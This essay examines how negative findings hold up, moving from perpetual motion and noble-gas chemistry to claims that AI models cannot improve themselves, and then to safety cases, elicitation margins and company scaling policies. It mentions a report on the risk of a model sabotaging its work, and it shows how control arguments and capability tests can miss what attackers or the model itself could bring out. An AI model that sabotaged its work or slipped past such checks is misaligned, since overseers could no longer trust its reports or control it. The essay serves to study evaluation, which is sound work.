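Inventors have spent centuries on machines that would keep doing useful work with no supply of energy. A popular design is a wheel with shifting weights that are supposed to keep one side always heavier. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining such proposals, based largely on mechanics and a long record of failure. The general law of conservation of energy came in the next century.

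The argument for the wheel takes one line. A weight of mass m that descends through a height h supplies energy mgh, where g is the strength of gravity. To return to the top it must climb the same height, which takes mgh again. However the inventor arranges the levers, the net gain per turn is

mgh − mgh = 0

and friction makes it a loss. For machines of any other kind, let Q be the heat that the machine absorbs in one cycle, W the work it does, and ΔU the change in its stored energy. Conservation of energy requires

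W = Q − ΔU

if heat is the only energy that enters. At the end of a full cycle the machine is back in its original state, so ΔU = 0 and W = Q. Without energy from outside, W = 0. The equation doesn't mention wheels, magnets or pipes, so the result also holds for designs that nobody has drawn yet.

Conservation of energy alone would permit a ship that takes heat from the sea and turns all of it into motion, because Q is then positive. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out. If a machine takes heat Q from surroundings at temperature T, the *entropy* of the surroundings, roughly a measure of disorder, falls by Q/T. The machine ends each cycle unchanged, so nothing offsets the fall and total entropy would decrease. Under the second law, that does not happen on this scale. An inventor who checked a design only against conservation of energy could therefore still be wrong about whether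 it would work.

The wording of the claim matters here too. In the 1760s the London jeweler James Cox presented a clock that wound itself using changes in air pressure. It was not a counterexample, because it drew energy from the atmosphere. A planet that orbits for billions of years is not a counterexample either, because the claim concerns machines that deliver work.

### Failed trials and general laws

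The claims about xenon and Viki were *trial-based*, meaning that they rested on failed attempts. The claim about perpetual motion is now *law-based*, because any successful attempt would have to violate a principle that covers every design. A trial-based negative applies to new conditions only to the extent that they resemble those in the trials, while a law-based negative applies wherever the law does, including to modifications that nobody has thought of.

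The law of conservation of energy also depends on trials, since nobody has checked it in every possible machine, but those trials were successful measurements. In the 1840s James Joule used falling weights to stir water and measured how much the water warmed. He found a fixed rate of exchange between work and heat, and other methods gave closely similar values. A sizable violation of the law would have produced a different value, so these experiments provided much more information than a wheel that stops turning.

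People also easily mistake a familiar generalization for a law. The American Chemical Society writes that people regarded the inertness of the noble gases as a law. Chemists explained this inertness by the gases' very stable electron arrangement, but their theory didn't rule out a reagent that could disturb it. Walther Kossel in 1916, and later Pauling, noticed that xenon holds its electrons less tightly than the lighter noble gases do, and used this to predict compounds. It helps to check whether a supposed law constrains some quantity in every attempt, as conservation of energy does. If it only explains why past attempts failed, a stronger attempt may succeed.

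Most negative findings about AI models rest on trials, though a few cases come close to showing that modified versions would fail too. Suppose a program accepts only a secret key of 128 random bits, and an AI system has no information about the key. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, so trying them all at a billion guesses per second would take about 10^22 years. No scaffold or fine-tuning improves the odds of any single guess. There is much weaker support for the claim that nobody can use the model to get past the program, because the system might find a flaw in the program or steal the key instead of guessing it.

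When a finding rests on trials, it is still useful to state which changes it covers. "Normal human cells stop dividing after about 50 doublings unless somebody alters their genes" was a safer claim than "human cells cannot divide forever", and other biologists could see from it what remained untested. But stating a finding's limits does not show that it holds everywhere within them. The claim "Xenon does not react with fluorine in an electric discharge" is quite precise about its conditions, yet Hoppe refuted it by changing the gas mixture.

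### Why the overturned cases are famous

These cases can't show how often negative findings are overturned. Labinger notes that publishing a failure, as Yost and Kaye did, was relatively rare, and that there were probably other failed attempts to make noble gases react that nobody knows about. Yost and Kaye's paper attracted interest mainly because Bartlett later succeeded.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose scientists publish 1,000 negative findings and later work overturns 50 of them. If historians write about 40 of the overturned findings and 10 of the 950 that held, 80% of the findings in their histories will have been overturned, compared with 5% of all the findings.

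The opposite error is also possible. Some negative findings have survived only because nobody seriously tried to overturn them, so counting every survivor as confirmed would make the rate of overturned findings look too low. The claim that xenon forms no compounds, for example, would have counted as confirmed until 1962, when Neil Bartlett made one.

Even well-known reversals are often explained incorrectly. Pauling later misremembered Yost's quartz apparatus as nickel. Bartlett blamed the failure on the quartz and the electric discharge, but Hoppe had used both successfully. These errors, like the lithium story about Castle Bravo, are a reason to check the original papers before drawing a lesson from any such case.

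To measure how often negative findings fail, researchers would have to list them when they first appear, follow them all for a fixed period, and record how hard anyone tried to overturn each one. A rate from chemistry would still be a poor guide to AI. Bartlett made his compound 29 years after Yost and Kaye's paper, and the cells with added telomerase came 37 years after Hayflick and Moorhead's. Glazunov and Brand overturned Meta's low scores within months, using models that were already available.

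## Claims that current models cannot improve themselves

In most of the AI cases so far, people modified the system, although Wei and colleagues also had a model revise its own prompts and scaffold. People who say that current models cannot improve themselves are claiming that a model can't make such modifications on its own. If they are wrong, a modification budget allows more changes than it seems to, because the model can supply some of the skilled labor.

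### Four different claims

"Cannot improve itself" has at least four meanings.

| Claim | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| A model cannot correct its own answers | Without outside hints, its revised answers are right more often than its first ones |
| A model cannot improve its scaffold | It rewrites the software around it, and the new system does better on tasks it has not seen |
| A model cannot train a better version of itself | It runs the training of a successor that outperforms it |
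| A model cannot sustain accelerating improvement | Each round of improvement makes the next one faster, for many rounds |

Evidence on one claim doesn't settle the others. A model that can't tell whether its answers are right may still improve its scaffold if a set of tests shows which version works better. A scaffold may improve for ten rounds and then stop. AI may also speed up research at an AI company even if no model could do the research alone.

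Researchers also disagree about what the "self" in "self-improvement" requires. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires a process that runs without continuous human supervision and builds on its own earlier results, but allows outside verifiers. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses an older distinction between weak self-improvement, which raises performance by a fixed method, and strong self-improvement, which also improves the method. According to that paper, no deployed system has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

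### Correcting its own answers

The best-known negative finding on the first claim comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang summarize it, models without outside feedback could not fix their own reasoning errors, and their revised answers were often worse.

A little arithmetic shows how revision can do harm. Suppose a model's first answers are right 80% of the time. When it reviews them, it spoils 10% of the right answers and repairs 25% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to

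0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 77%

If a model gets 80% of answers right and can fix 25% of its mistakes, an outside check that identifies the wrong answers raises its accuracy to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85%, because the model can leave the right ones alone. Without the check, the model is just as able to fix a mistake but can't reliably tell which answers need fixing. Better models have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil, so they need better judgment to gain from a review.

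Huang and colleagues tested models that nobody had trained specifically to correct their own answers. In 2024, researchers began training models to do so. One method, RISE, fine-tuned models to revise their failed attempts over several rounds. Developers now also train leading models to reason at length before they answer, which often includes going back over earlier steps. The 2023 finding may still be correct for the models it covered, but it is no longer a good guide to models with this training.

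The evidence is still mixed in 2026. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that a model's judgment of its own work remains fragile and that gains from self-revision level off after a few rounds, though much of their evidence comes from older models. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which two Claude models had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. At most 2.9% of rounds made the code worse, which looks much better than the 2023 result. But the experiment stopped each attempt as soon as the code passed its tests, so the models could not spoil a correct repair.

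In some runs, the models also learned which tests their last attempt had failed. This made no detectable difference, but the experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting one, so it doesn't show whether models still need outside feedback.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The second claim has fared worse. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple programming agent, which consists of a frozen model, a command line and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

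1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

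Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset of up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

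The best of many agents on 50 tasks was probably partly lucky, which may explain why its score fell from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full set. The SWE-bench figure may be a little high for the same reason. But the improvement did not come only from fitting the test, because it carried over to another test and a newer model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench scaffold raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

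Two comparison runs each left out one part of the method. In the first, the starting agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Scores rose early but soon leveled off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest version, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full method beat both on both benchmarks. The first comparison matters more for self-improvement because it suggests that better agents were also better at making further improvements. It also shows that some of the gain didn't depend on the editing agent improving.

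Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The system learned to view files by line and to replace short passages instead of whole files. It also began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best, so part of the gain came from these repeated attempts inside the agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine refutes the claim that a model cannot improve its scaffold, at least for programming tasks with automatic tests. It does not show a system improving itself alone, because people supplied the tasks and wrote the outer program, which the agents could not change. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the scaffold changes while another model, o3-mini, solved the exercises, so a model improved a scaffold for its own use only in the SWE-bench run, which took about two weeks.

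The SWE-bench scores are also less informative than they once seemed. Zhang and colleagues used the Verified subset because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. But Epoch AI reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said the subset was no longer a useful measure, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The two scaffolds in the SWE-bench run used the same model and were scored with the same faulty tests, so these flaws probably don't explain the whole rise from 20% to 50%. But they make 50% a poor estimate of how many unfamiliar problems the system could fix. The Polyglot result is more reliable, since models were less likely to have trained on those exercises.

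### Successors that change the scaffold or the weights

Later systems use the records of past attempts more fully. The Huxley Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its attempts at several tasks, or its failure at one task with another agent's attempt at the same task. These comparisons make it easier to tell whether a failure came from a weakness in the scaffold or from chance.

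The Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing its scaffold but not its weights. This removed about 86% of the model's failures. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Polyglot also guided the search for this scaffold, so performance on unfamiliar work may be lower. Still, an evaluator who had tested the Qwen model only with its first scaffold would have greatly underestimated its ability on this benchmark.

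*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that also changes the weights. A model reads the full record of each attempt, then either rewrites the scaffold or starts a round of reinforcement learning with a method it chooses. On all three tasks, it began with the scaffold and turned to training when progress stalled.

| Task | First scaffold | Best with scaffold changes only | Best with training too |
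|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% correct | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing fast code for an AI chip (score, higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene data (score, higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

On the chip task, scaffold changes made the code only 14% faster, and training then made it about 12 times faster than that. If evaluators had stopped when the scaffold search leveled off, they would have had decent evidence about scaffold search but very poor evidence about the budget reading of the claim.

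The gene task shows that a search may stall before it reaches the frozen model's limit. Most of the last gain came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The scaffold search never produced these lines, but any programmer who knew that the data were counts could have added this step to the scaffold or mentioned it in the prompt.

This is not quite a counterexample to the third claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed the retraining of a different model, gpt-oss-120b, so no model trained its own successor. The training also scored attempts at the legal task on the test questions themselves, which makes 70.1% an unreliable estimate of performance on new cases. Hebbar and colleagues do show that a model can manage the fine-tuning of another model on a narrow task with a clear score, but training a new leading model is a much larger job.

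### What a model can learn from its own output

Some researchers argue on theoretical grounds that self-improvement must fail. Hector Zenil argued in January 2026 that a model trained only on its own output cannot gain information. The September revision, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), makes a narrower claim.

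Let Q be the probabilities that a model gives to possible texts, and R those of a successor that trains to imitate it. The successor's average loss, which training tries to reduce, is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is the entropy of Q, which the successor can't change. The second measures how far R is from Q, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. In practice the successor is likely to be a slightly worse copy, because each generation learns from a limited sample. If the successor adopts the frequencies in N samples, a standard measure of diversity shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N every generation.

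Like the result about perpetual motion, this negative result follows from a law, but it covers only successors that imitate everything the model produces. A verifier can change what the successor imitates. Suppose a model proves a theorem correctly in 5% of its attempts. A successor that imitates all the attempts will also succeed about 5% of the time. If a proof checker first discards the incorrect attempts, the successor learns only from correct proofs, and a perfect imitator would always succeed on this theorem. The formula still holds, but the successor's target is no longer the model's own output distribution.

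Zenil and colleagues accept that a system can improve by training on data it generated itself if an independent check is available. Their examples are proof checkers, the rules of chess and the measured speed of a program. Such training needs almost no human-written material.

A proof checker can help a model even though every theorem already follows from the axioms. Under the data-processing inequality, no calculation can produce more information about something than its inputs contain, but a system with limited time can't use everything its inputs contain. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 boxes holds a coin. Finding it takes 10 bits of information, and a person who opens half the boxes learns 5.5 bits on average. Opening more boxes provides more information, although their contents haven't changed. A proof checker helps a model in much the same way, whereas a laboratory experiment can supply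 information that was not in the model's data.

The revision also corrects an earlier formulation that was too strong: the share of outside data need not stay above a fixed minimum. If the share in generation t is 1/(t + 2), it falls toward zero, but the difference between the model and the outside data still shrinks to 1/(t + 1) of its initial size. After 99 generations, outside data make up about 1% of the update, and 99% of the original difference is gone.

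Very general self-improvement still faces a serious problem. A chess program can rely on fixed rules, but a system meant to improve at everything must also improve its methods of judging success. If it judges those methods by its own standards too, it may become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Zenil and colleagues therefore say that self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis", building explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them. Their definition includes neural networks that do this, and they write that leading systems such as Fable and Astra have adopted such methods, so their argument gives little reason to think that those systems cannot improve themselves.

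### A ceiling without a steady slowdown

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ask whether a system with a frozen model must run out of improvements. Let V₀ be the quality of its work at the start, on a scale with a fixed maximum, V* the highest quality it can ever reach with these weights, and g₁, g₂ and so on the average gains from successive rounds. If every round is an improvement, then

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … ≤ V* − V₀

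An endless series of positive gains can have a finite sum only if the gains approach zero. This is easy to prove, and the researchers also checked the algebra with the proof software Lean.

The inequality does not determine when the gains shrink or require each to be smaller than the last. Suppose quality starts at 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.90. Three rounds add 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and an evaluator concludes that the system has nearly finished improving. In the fourth round, the agent writes a tool for testing each change separately, which lets it attempt repairs it could not check before, and quality jumps by 0.20. The total gain is now 0.28, well below the 0.60 that the ceiling allows. Freezing the model therefore guarantees a ceiling but not a steady slowdown. This matters for rules that require new tests only after retraining, because a system can improve sharply without it.

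The result depends on two assumptions that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state but do not prove. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can let the model reach new solutions without any change to its weights. The second is that the weights set a limit that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

The first assumption is plausible. Naptime, which was written by people, let GPT-4 Turbo solve security tasks that it would probably never have solved by repeating the original prompt. The Gödel machines wrote their own scaffolds, but their published scores don't show whether these let the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before or just solve the same tasks more reliably.

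The second assumption may be true without being reassuring, because the proof does not establish how high the ceiling is. A scaffold can also contain other models. If a frozen model can write training code and has enough computing power, it might train a stronger model and call it as a tool. The original weights would no longer limit the system much, even though they had not changed.

The researchers' data are inconclusive. In the experiment with 55 software problems, the average gain fell from 0.156 in the first measured step to 0.029 in the third for the stronger model, and from 0.097 to 0.033 for the weaker one. But solved problems could no longer improve and the remaining ones were harder, so the average could have fallen even without a limit on improvement. The amount of changed code also declined over time in 401 real programming sessions with AI. It declined similarly in 9,395 sessions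 from before AI tools, so the decline may just reflect how people and machines edit programs.

(The experiment also gives a good example of a faulty test. When the researchers first ran their scoring program on solutions known to be correct, 23 of 50 failed. Without this check, they would have blamed the models.)

They describe, but did not run, an experiment that could decide the question. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Every scaffold would get the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success. If the share of tasks solved in many attempts stayed the same for all four, rewriting the scaffold would not have expanded the range of tasks the model can solve. If the share rose during a run only for the scaffold that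 writes its own tools, that would strongly support the hypothesis.

### Faster research at Anthropic

The fourth claim is about whether improvement can keep accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence so far. It examined how much AI speeds up research and development (R&D) at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data.

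METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

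METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it in the coming year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

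A doubled pace is not yet sustained acceleration. Suppose the first generation of models takes six months to develop and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. After three such steps, the pace has almost doubled. If the pattern never ended, the total time for all future generations would be

6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

Something would stop this before the end. In another possible history, the pace doubles and then stays constant, because AI has taken over the work it can do and people still do the rest. The two histories look the same until the pace has doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's measurements make compounding more plausible but don't show that it occurs.

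### Helping with research and doing it alone

Nor does a doubled pace show that AI can do the research by itself. Suppose AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k, and people do the rest at the old speed. If the steps follow one another, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 60% and k = 6, research goes twice as fast, but people still do 40% of the original work, and research would stop without them. AI could also double the speed of research by making every step twice as fast, even if it couldn't complete any step without a person.

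Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of public models on tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff thought none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both findings concern public models on tasks that require judgment. They are weaker evidence about the stronger models that companies use internally, and they are compatible with a large speedup in work that is easy to check.

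In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it didn't account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. A model that can't replace a research team could still help the team soon build a much stronger model.

The public version of the August report said that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which called it plausible that the speedup had passed that factor. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of that version's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed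 the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra explains that to meet this threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and it could be true even if every current model failed to do AI research alone.

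## How safety arguments and rules use negative findings

Companies and regulators rely on negative findings when they decide whether a model may be released. Since 2024, researchers have tried to write down this reasoning as *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

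### The premises of an inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an *inability argument*, the robber is an infant who could not steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it, while in a *control argument* the robber is in jail. For an AI system, the inability argument has six premises and must hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction.

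| Premise | Is it about later modification? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has found the ways to cause the harm | No | Research on threats, with experts in the field |
| 2. A system that fails certain harmless stand-in tasks cannot cause the harm in those ways | No | Reasons to think that every route to the harm requires the skills tested |
| 3. The system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning | Only the modifications tried | Test results from the fine-tuned system |
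| 4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability | Partly | Experiments on when fine-tuning misses an ability |
| 5. The system will keep failing as it learns or as people modify it | Yes | A large margin and a forecast, or continued testing with secured weights |
| 6. The red team is about as good as users, and the system itself, at finding ways to cause harm | Yes, because users may build better scaffolds | A comparison of the team's skill, resources and motivation with those of likely attackers |

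OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss provided evidence for premise 3. Premise 5 goes furthest beyond what any test shows. Clymer and colleagues describe how an AI system might gain new abilities, as infants do when they grow up. For example, a model that cannot help build a biological weapon might work out the missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

A developer can support premise 5 by testing the system repeatedly after release. This works only if the weights are secure, since otherwise the developer could not withdraw the system after a bad result. But securing the weights is a restriction, and Clymer and colleagues list it as a prerequisite of control arguments. A company that relies on repeated tests has therefore shown only that its model is safe while the company controls the weights and keeps testing, which is a much weaker claim than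 "the model cannot do it."

Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be very strong for weak systems such as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They expect these arguments to fail for systems that could automate half of all cognitive work, because such systems would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

### An argument about cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Its main example is the risk that a model helps people with technical skills but no security expertise attack critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators use one set of security puzzles to test finding flaws and another to test exploiting them. They also need to know how novices and apprentices score without the model. If the model does not bring novices up to the apprentices'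 level, they conclude that it doesn't help novices enough to matter.

Under the template, how much effort evaluators should put into modifying the model depends on the specified attacker. For unskilled attackers, a limited elicitation effort may be enough. For the most capable ones, evaluators should add tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and continue until further work brings little improvement.

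Goemans and colleagues also list *defeaters*, reasons why a claim may be false despite the evidence for it. People who discover a better scaffold may keep it secret, and a government may have a private database of software flaws that would make better training data than the evaluators have. They suggest a conservative threshold for both cases, so that an unexpected improvement does not immediately make the model dangerous. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring and an emergency plan to take the model offline. But harm may come faster than the monitors can react, and a company has strong incentives not to shut down its product.

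The template treats every claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities in future. This would make a long argument look less secure. If the six premises of an inability argument were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be

0.95^6 ≈ 74%

A false premise would not make the model dangerous, but the argument would no longer show that it is safe.

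Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that these arguments start too late. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A developer's safety case should likewise cover earlier decisions, such as changing the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons. This is an especially good point about modified systems, because a modifier has to undo such a decision, whereas a model's failure on a test doesn't itself create anything to undo. The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because engineers choose what each part of an aircraft does, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

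### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulation require developers to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications. If an assumption is not justified, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. For high-risk systems, they would halt development unless the assumptions are very likely to hold.

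Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some assumptions about human misuse, for example by letting evaluators fine-tune a version without safety training while giving the public only monitored access. They see no current way to justify the assumption that evaluators have found everything a model could do when acting on its own. They also say nobody can yet rigorously support developers' assumption that warning signs will appear well before a dangerous ability does.

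This is why Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations are useful but should not be the main way to ensure safety. Even when testing for misuse, evaluators need an advantage over attackers, and they lose most of it if the model's weights leak.

The proposal would improve many published negative findings even without the threat of a halt, because companies would have to state and justify assumptions such as "nobody will build a much better scaffold this year."

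### How large a margin has to be

A margin works like the safety buffer that Epoch AI recommends. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can solve only the easiest version is further from being dangerous than one that fails only the hardest.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose evaluators measure ability in *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as if they were additional computing power. Models become dangerous at 100 units. The tested model, with the evaluators' best scaffold and fine-tuning, performs at 10 units, so its margin is tenfold. New scaffolds and training methods then triple its effective compute every six months. After t months it performs at

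10 × 3^(t/6)

units, and reaches 100 after about 12.6 months.

Now suppose the evaluators missed an improvement that multiplies effective compute by 2.5 and that skilled attackers already have. In the attackers' hands, the model starts at 25 units and becomes dangerous after about 7.6 months. The evaluators test again after six months and measure 30 units, which leaves a margin of 3.3. They expect only a threefold gain before the next test, so they keep the model online, and it becomes dangerous less than two months later.

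To prevent this, the margin at each test has to cover both the expected gain before the next test and whatever the evaluators have missed:

3 × 2.5 = 7.5

The model would pass this stricter rule at the first test and fail it after six months, when attackers could reach only 75 units. The company would still need time to act, so the margin should be slightly larger.

Real margins are harder to measure than the one in the example, which assumes that evaluators know how much attackers can add, that progress is steady, and that one scale describes the danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a new elicitation method could bring out the warning signs and the dangerous ability at the same time, leaving no warning period. A model that narrowly fails every part of a task might also learn the missing parts from information in its prompt.

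### Hosted models and released weights

In the example, a company that hosts the model can take it offline after six months. It can also reduce the modification budget by refusing to sell fine-tuning or by selling it only to vetted customers. Clymer and colleagues say a developer might have to justify assuming, among other things, that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service.

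If the company had published the weights, it could not recall them after the second test, so the first margin would have to last for as long as anyone might use the model. If effective compute really tripled every six months for five years, the required margin would be

3^10 × 2.5 ≈ 148,000

That figure is almost certainly too high. Better software may improve a frozen model only up to a point, and someone who trains the model heavily enough is in effect building a new one. Stronger open models may also make the old one irrelevant. But the company would have to estimate these effects before the release, whereas a company that hosts its model can correct a bad estimate at the next test.

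Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can modify them as freely as if the company had released them. Any safety argument that relies on repeated tests or restricted fine-tuning therefore also relies on the company's security.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Companies have put some of these devices into their own safety policies. Anthropic's policy has changed considerably, as its published list of changes shows.

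| Version | Effort in elicitation | Margin | When to test or report again |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1% of compute | Sixfold | Every three months |
| October 2024 | Match the effort expected of likely attackers | An argument that the model is far enough from each threshold | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements made after training |
| July 2026 | No figure | No figure | A report every three to six months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model |

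Anthropic gave practical reasons for the 2024 changes. Three-month intervals had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and the science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also publicly records where it fell short of the first version. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The missing techniques mattered more than the delay, since any user could have added them with almost no effort.

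Under the 2024 rule, better scaffolds could eventually trigger a new assessment even if Anthropic did not retrain the model. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed release under the existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a written analysis of each threat. It requires an extra analysis when the company publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A better scaffold for an existing model doesn't require one, though the next regular report must cover every publicly deployed model. The policy describes some attackers in detail, including a team seeking new biological or chemical weapons with millions of dollars and support from people with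 recent doctorates from leading programs. This gives evaluators a rough modification budget, but the policy doesn't specify how much they must spend to match it.

Anthropic is also finding it harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

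### Other companies and the law

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Three of the criteria directly concern modified systems. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its scores are for the earlier version.

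| What the policy should contain | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation thorough enough to match real attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| How often to repeat the tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| How improvements after training affect the results | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |

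OpenAI had the best description of how to elicit a model's abilities, but no company did well at accounting for later improvements. Microsoft promised to reassess its models at least every six months to keep up with progress in fine-tuning and tools. This covers new scaffolds, although one released the day after an assessment could go unexamined for half a year. Naver, a South Korean internet company, planned new tests after three months or a sixfold increase in performance. Google DeepMind's policy takes account of some information from outside the tests, such as the company's progress in speeding up AI research. The company may also update its safety cases if monitoring after release makes this necessary, which leaves it to decide when a new scaffold matters.

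Most companies did not commit to tracking changes outside their own models, such as the falling cost of elicitation. A high score reflects a written commitment, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's practice may differ.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

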